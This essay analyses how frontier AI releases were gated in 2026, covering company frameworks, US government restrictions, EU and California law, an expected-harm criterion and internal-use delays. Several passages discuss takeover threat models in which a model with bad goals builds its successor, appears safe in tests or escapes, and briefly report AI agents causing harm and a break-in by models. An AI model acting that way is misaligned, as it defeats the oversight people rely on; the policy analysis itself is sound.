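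In February 2026 Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its list of possible thresholds without ever having set a threshold for them. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, yet Anthropic kept it off general sale. Anthropic was the more cautious company in this case despite having no threshold, but if it had put the model on general sale, outsiders could not have pointed to a written rule against doing so.

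OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards needed for a model at its Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate ones, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, it was still promising to revise the framework.

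OpenAI had meanwhile tightened its practice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation, and monitoring that extends to every use of Astra with tools, including use outside training and tests. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Some work on Astra met the new requirements and continued, while much of the rest waited. On 3 September the company released the model with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened.

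The threshold was in place 16 months ahead, but OpenAI defined many of the safeguards in the same summer it needed them, while part of its research was on hold. The new safeguards may be good, but a company in that position has a strong reason to settle for what it can build quickly, and nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the safeguards were enough.

### The US government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before public release, so officials could check for national security risks. NDTV Profit reported that the government and the companies had 60 days to work out the details. Two decisions about particular models came before they had finished.

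Citing national security, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for all users, days after their release. Anthropic believed officials had acted after discovering a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The models later returned with a classifier that blocks the reported technique.

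Officials had been worried since the spring, when Anthropic warned of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of alarming everyone, but granted that the warning had some truth to it.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers the government had approved. It limited the release at the administration's request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI judged that Sol, the most powerful version, was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. But it acknowledged that combining Sol with other tools might create risks it had not foreseen,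 and gave this as a reason for the phased release.

OpenAI objected to the government's role and did not want such a process to become the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI accepted the limit as the fastest way to a wider release, which followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

A broad group of security experts criticised the action against Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in his industry thought the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, of research on Fable 5. He found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose.

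The dispute depends on whether Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, could do anything dangerous that those other models could not. Testers could largely settle this by giving all the models the same tasks and publishing the scores. If Fable 5 did no better, the suspension removed little danger, since attackers could switch models. If it did much better, the government had a case for acting quickly, even if harmless users were also affected.

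Officials do not lose sales when they delay a model, so in that respect they are more independent than a chief executive. But the news reports describe no published test or threshold for either decision, and OpenAI's chief executive was negotiating with the commerce secretary two days before the limited release. The administration was also in conflict with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. A published criterion would have made it easier to tell whether this conflict influenced the order.

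### What the law requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or judge whether someone should get a loan. Under Article 14, the person overseeing such a system must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The company still has to work out what that safe state is, and the Cruise crash showed how hard this can be.

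Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this but does not require them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

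Articles 57 to 60 deal with testing:

- Article 57 tells every member country to provide a regulatory sandbox. This is a supervised programme for developing and testing a system, not an isolated computer, and the authority can stop a test if the company cannot reduce a serious risk. The original deadline was August 2026.
- Article 58 covers how companies apply and take part.
- Article 59 lets them reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain projects in the public interest.
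- Article 60 allows tests of listed high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The company needs an approved plan and, as a rule, the participants' consent. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The Act does not require a company to use a sandbox or test its system in the real world before selling it, or to release it gradually. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 come under separate rules, in force since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and can follow a code of practice to show that they do.

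California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews catastrophic risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. When developers release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of these risks and outside evaluators' role in it. Unlike a drug maker, an AI developer in California does not need a regulator's approval to release its product. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a common standard. A vague framework is therefore safer for the company, because it is harder to break.

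In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both sets of rules. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI has not yet set detailed risk levels for manipulation. The new framework applies to internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight.

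The document improves on the rule for going back. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. For models under the EU rules, it must reassess the risk and update its report if it has good reason to think the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds.

### A common criterion based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' different wordings with one measure, the extra harm to expect in a year if a developer releases a model in a particular way. For each of ten types of cyberattack, they calculate

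$$\text{extra harm} = q \times N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts a year without AI, $q$ the extra attempts that AI makes possible, as a share of $N$, $P$ the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and $h$ the damage if it does. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, 10% more with AI, and $4 million in damage per success. They take $P = 0.6$ from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten simulated attacks. That gives $5{,}000 \times 0.6 \times \$4$ million, or $12 billion.

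The ten types total $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online. For other conditions of release, the researchers multiply each type's figure by the share of the danger that remains.

| Who can use the model | Factor | Expected extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a copy of the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
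| Vetted customers, online | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these results with a $1 billion threshold taken from SB 53. To get below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted online access. On these figures, vetted access would achieve this, but ordinary safety filters would not.

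The researchers acknowledge that the factors are their own unsourced guesses. They start from a total of $500 billion a year for cybercrime, though the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the figures for the ten types to add up to that total. They count no benefit from defenders using AI. The $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident, not a year of small ones. They are confident in only one result, that the estimate for open online access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range, and they do not want the calculation alone to decide a release.

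Even that result depends little on what the model can do. The estimate is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because most of the total comes from assumed growth in phishing, scams and common malware. If the criterion had been used to decide which models could be deployed, it would have kept much weaker models offline too. If such models do add a tenth to the world's cybercrime, the increase might not show in the statistics, because estimates of the total differ tenfold.

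The low figure for internal use also covers only theft, break-ins and misuse by staff. It leaves out harm that a model causes by its own actions, such as the harm OpenAI's agents caused at Hugging Face before anyone outside OpenAI had access to them.

The paper proposes requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack within a fixed amount of computing at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of the dollar figures. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, the researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten runs, for example, puts it at about 0.3%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would also have a 60% chance of failing all ten runs and not triggering the safeguards.

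Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 5% would prevent a single lucky run from triggering the extra safeguards. The safeguards would then apply only after at least three successes in ten runs, so Mythos Preview would still need them, but GPT-5.5, with two successes, would not. More runs would narrow the interval, but someone would still have to choose the 5% threshold.

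## Can delaying public release increase the risk?

Anterola and colleagues estimated that use by a developer's own staff causes almost no extra harm, which would mean that a developer with doubts about a model can safely keep using it in-house. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on a notes page of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that doing so while delaying public release can increase the risk. It tentatively advises developers not to delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

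### The gap between internal and public models

The post is mainly about two dangers. An AI might take power in pursuit of goals that no human has, or it might do so on behalf of one person or a small group. A simplified account of how either could happen has three steps:

1. A company gives a new model to its staff but not to the public.
2. The model does much of the research for a stronger successor.
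3. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

A test before release may not prevent the disaster in the third step, because the model in the second step helped determine the successor's goals. If that model had bad goals and did the research by itself, the successor may have them too, and it may be capable enough to appear safe in the test. It might also outmanoeuvre the people who decide on its release, or escape. Somebody might steal it, or competition might push the company to sell it anyway. In *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario, an AI called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5, so a release test in 2028 would come too late.

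Delay also leaves the public further behind a company's internal models. The gap is the models' monthly rate of improvement multiplied by the months of delay, so it grows when improvement speeds up, even if the delay stays the same. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a four-month delay puts the public about as far behind as an eight-month delay would have the year before.

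When the gap between internal and public models grows, outside researchers have only weaker models to study, and the few people who control the strongest one gain an advantage over everyone else. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI speeds up AI development, governments may not notice new weapons and hacking abilities until it is too late to prepare. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, note that companies use their most powerful systems for months before release, which makes those systems a target for thieves and foreign states. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests before release do little to protect against theft.

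The takeover argument is weaker while people still do much of the research. Engineers who choose the training data and check the results can correct unwanted behavior before it reaches the next model, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of this work to AI but that its models can't yet build a successor by themselves, so the argument applies mostly to future models.

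*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that policies which delay release do more harm than good, though its author is "far from confident" of this and says they could easily change their mind. The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It considers the effect unclear over roughly one to five years and likely harmful after that. The author also thinks delaying release may be worthwhile if it leads companies to delay internal use later.

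### Why cyberattacks and biological weapons differ

Delaying a release helps if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. In computer security, maintainers can repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model, which was Anthropic's reason for limiting Mythos Preview. This works only until another developer releases an equally capable model without good safeguards. If one company withholds its model for 12 months and a rival sells such a model after three, defenders get a three-month head start. For the other nine months, attackers can use the rival's model while the first company's customers are still waiting for theirs.

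WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that Chinese models trail them by six to 12 months at most. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of their models and can't recall the copies. If these open models stay about a year behind, defenders have about that long to prepare for any ability that a US company withholds today. They may have somewhat longer, because Amodei's estimate is for Chinese models in general and the strongest ones may not be open.

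Public release also helps defenders that no programme has vetted, such as the technician who looks after a small hospital's computers. The technician and a criminal can both use the model to find a badly configured server, so who gains more depends on how quickly each acts.

Biological defence is much slower than software defence. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19, developed at record speed, took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to its first authorisation. Vaccine makers also need to know which germ to target. A few months' head start therefore helps them much less than it helps software maintainers.

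Refusals work better in biology than in computer security. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology, but that developers can refuse dangerous requests without hurting defenders. Very few doctors need instructions for making a virus spread more easily, whereas a software maintainer often needs to know exactly how an attack on a program works. A developer can therefore release a model for most purposes while blocking dangerous biology requests. Fable 5's safeguards did this, although they also blocked professional biologists.

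These differences call for different gates on release. In computer security, it makes sense to tie release to the repair of flaws, but in biology a developer should wait until the model's refusals withstand determined attempts to get round them, because one failure could start an epidemic. Refusals give no lasting protection once the weights are public, so the case against publishing weights is strongest for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

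### Many small steps or one large one

OpenAI has long had another reason for releasing models early. In early 2023 it argued that society adapts better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one very powerful system that arrives without warning. People find out how each system affects their work, and lawmakers can write rules for something they have used. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and it is meant to change the people and institutions around a product, unlike a canary release, which is used to find faults in the product itself.

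Suppose models improve by one step a month. A company that releases every month gives the public 12 small changes a year, while one that releases every January gives it a single change 12 times as large. With monthly releases, a teacher may see a chatbot that writes poor essays and change the homework before a better one arrives. With yearly releases, the first chatbot the teacher sees already writes excellent essays.

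This is plausible, but the steps also have to be far enough apart in time for institutions to adapt. A school may revise its exams once a year, and the European Union gave companies until December 2027 to meet duties under a law it passed in 2024. If five new models appear in that time, keeping the steps between them small helps the school and the lawmakers only a little. Criminals also learn from each release, and they can change their methods without waiting for approval.

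Keeping public models permanently behind those available to vetted defenders would give the defenders a lasting advantage. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes this as possibly the best strategy against catastrophic misuse, but expensive and hard to sustain. If the company later abandoned the strategy and released its best model at once, the public would face the large jump in capability that OpenAI's approach was meant to avoid.

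Giving access to a few organisations is a compromise, and the post's author guesses that it misses most of the benefits of a public release. How much it misses depends on the benefit. A security team that uses its access to repair Firefox protects everyone who installs the update. But that team can't find out how lonely teenagers use a chatbot, and its access doesn't reduce the power of a company that chooses who gets to use the system.

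Outsiders can also learn about a model without using it. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace reached the newspapers because evaluators had worked inside the company. But Anthropic kept much of the evidence behind that finding secret for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which cites TechCrunch. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full "employee-like access" they promised.

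### Staging the model's use inside the company

A check before public release comes too late if the danger begins inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes reversing the usual order for models that can do all or nearly all AI research, with companies releasing them publicly before using them to build the next model. Outsiders could then discover bad behaviour before a model had influenced its successor. But the public would encounter faults that employees might have found first, as OpenAI's employees did with its long-running model. The author accepts that internal use helps a company judge a model, but would prefer it to start with less sensitive work than AI research.

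Anthropic chose a waiting period. In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI could grow faster than people's ability to control it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, announced several delays and proposed a law.

| Measure | How long | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays the main training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models |
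| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough | Internal use |
| Anthropic limits internal use of one frontier model | No date given | Testing and limited use |
| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research | 14 days after training | Safety, alignment and security work |
| Amodei's proposed law would do the same at every frontier company | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency decides | Safety work |

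Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei explaining that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic is using the time partly to move staff to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees have moved and more than 100 others are following.

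The training delay slows the whole development cycle, but the release pause by itself widens the gap between internal and public models. Under the 14-day rule, a new model could start helping to build its successor on day 15, while the public still had no access to it. Whether the gap grows overall depends mostly on how long the release pause lasts, and Anthropic has not set an end date.

Amodei also wants the law to apply before release. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either. That would answer the AI Futures post's objection that rules triggered by public release give companies a reason to delay release but not internal use.

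### How much time the wait would buy

During the wait, a company can continue its research with the previous model. Suppose research runs at speed $a$ with the old model and at speed $b$ with the new one. In a wait of $w$ days, the company does work that would have taken $wa/b$ days with the new model, so it loses

$$w\left(1-\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

days. If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait costs 12 days. If it makes research three times as fast, the wait costs 40. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up most, which fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

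In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day rule could delay a loss of human control over AI by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. This assumes that people lose control after six more generations of AI and that no progress happens during the waits. He considers the delay hopelessly inadequate and wants Anthropic to stop.

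Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. With Häggström's assumptions, a 60-day wait would add 360 days and a 90-day wait would add 540. Useful research can plainly continue with the older model, and whether it does accounts for much of the difference from Gould and Bostock's result.

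A delay can still be useful if testers find faults during it, but 14 days is short. One break-in by Anthropic's models happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. A search during the waiting period might have found it sooner, if the company had known what to look for.

The rule also depends on how Anthropic interprets it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. For instance, a program that detects failing training runs could make a model safer but also help engineers build a stronger one. The proposed law is also open to interpretation, because it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the regulator compares each new model with the last one that completed the wait. According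 to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common measure.

### Rivals who do not wait

Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait alone. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop it first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

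The estimate of 126 days helps explain both positions. A delay of about four months could eliminate the lead of a company that is only a few months ahead of its US rivals. But it is shorter than the US lead over China, which Amodei estimates at six to 12 months. A law that bound every US company could therefore leave them ahead of Chinese developers, if the model is right and those developers don't speed up.

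In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government refused, he would resume research at the slowest pace the US could keep without losing to China.

Rival Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is a repost and not first-hand reporting. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, hours after Amodei's essay. Diario TI says their plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives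 the government no specific role.

Amodei hopes that good practices spread because recruits and customers ask for them. For example, OpenAI promised to have embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. Zvi objects that a company competing at the frontier to have this influence also pushes others to go faster.

The commercial cost of waiting is hard to judge. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November essay, according to WPXI. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected the new delay to cost little, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and the company had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in October.

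Releasing a model early helps competitors, who can use it in their research or train on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. If rivals catch up faster, the leading company has less time to spare for safety work. Classifiers that block help with frontier AI research, like those on Fable 5, may reduce this drawback if they work.

### Which facts would settle the dispute

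Companies could measure some of what the two sides disagree about. A company could test how much a new model speeds up research by randomly assigning similar projects to the old model or the new one and comparing the results. This would provide an estimate of $a/b$, and so of how much a waiting period delays the next model. Embedded evaluators could publish what share of the work people still direct and check. The smaller that share, the less a company can rely on a gate before public release.

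Whether a delay limits misuse depends mainly on how soon another developer offers the same ability without equivalent safeguards. If that takes two months and maintainers need six to repair the flaws, a delay by one company won't be enough. If it takes a year, the delay could protect most of the people who install repairs promptly.

The time needed to make superintelligent AI safe is much harder to estimate, because nobody has done it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to a reliable method. If he is right, a delay of 126 days would make little difference to the risk, whether or not the public had access to the latest model in the meantime.
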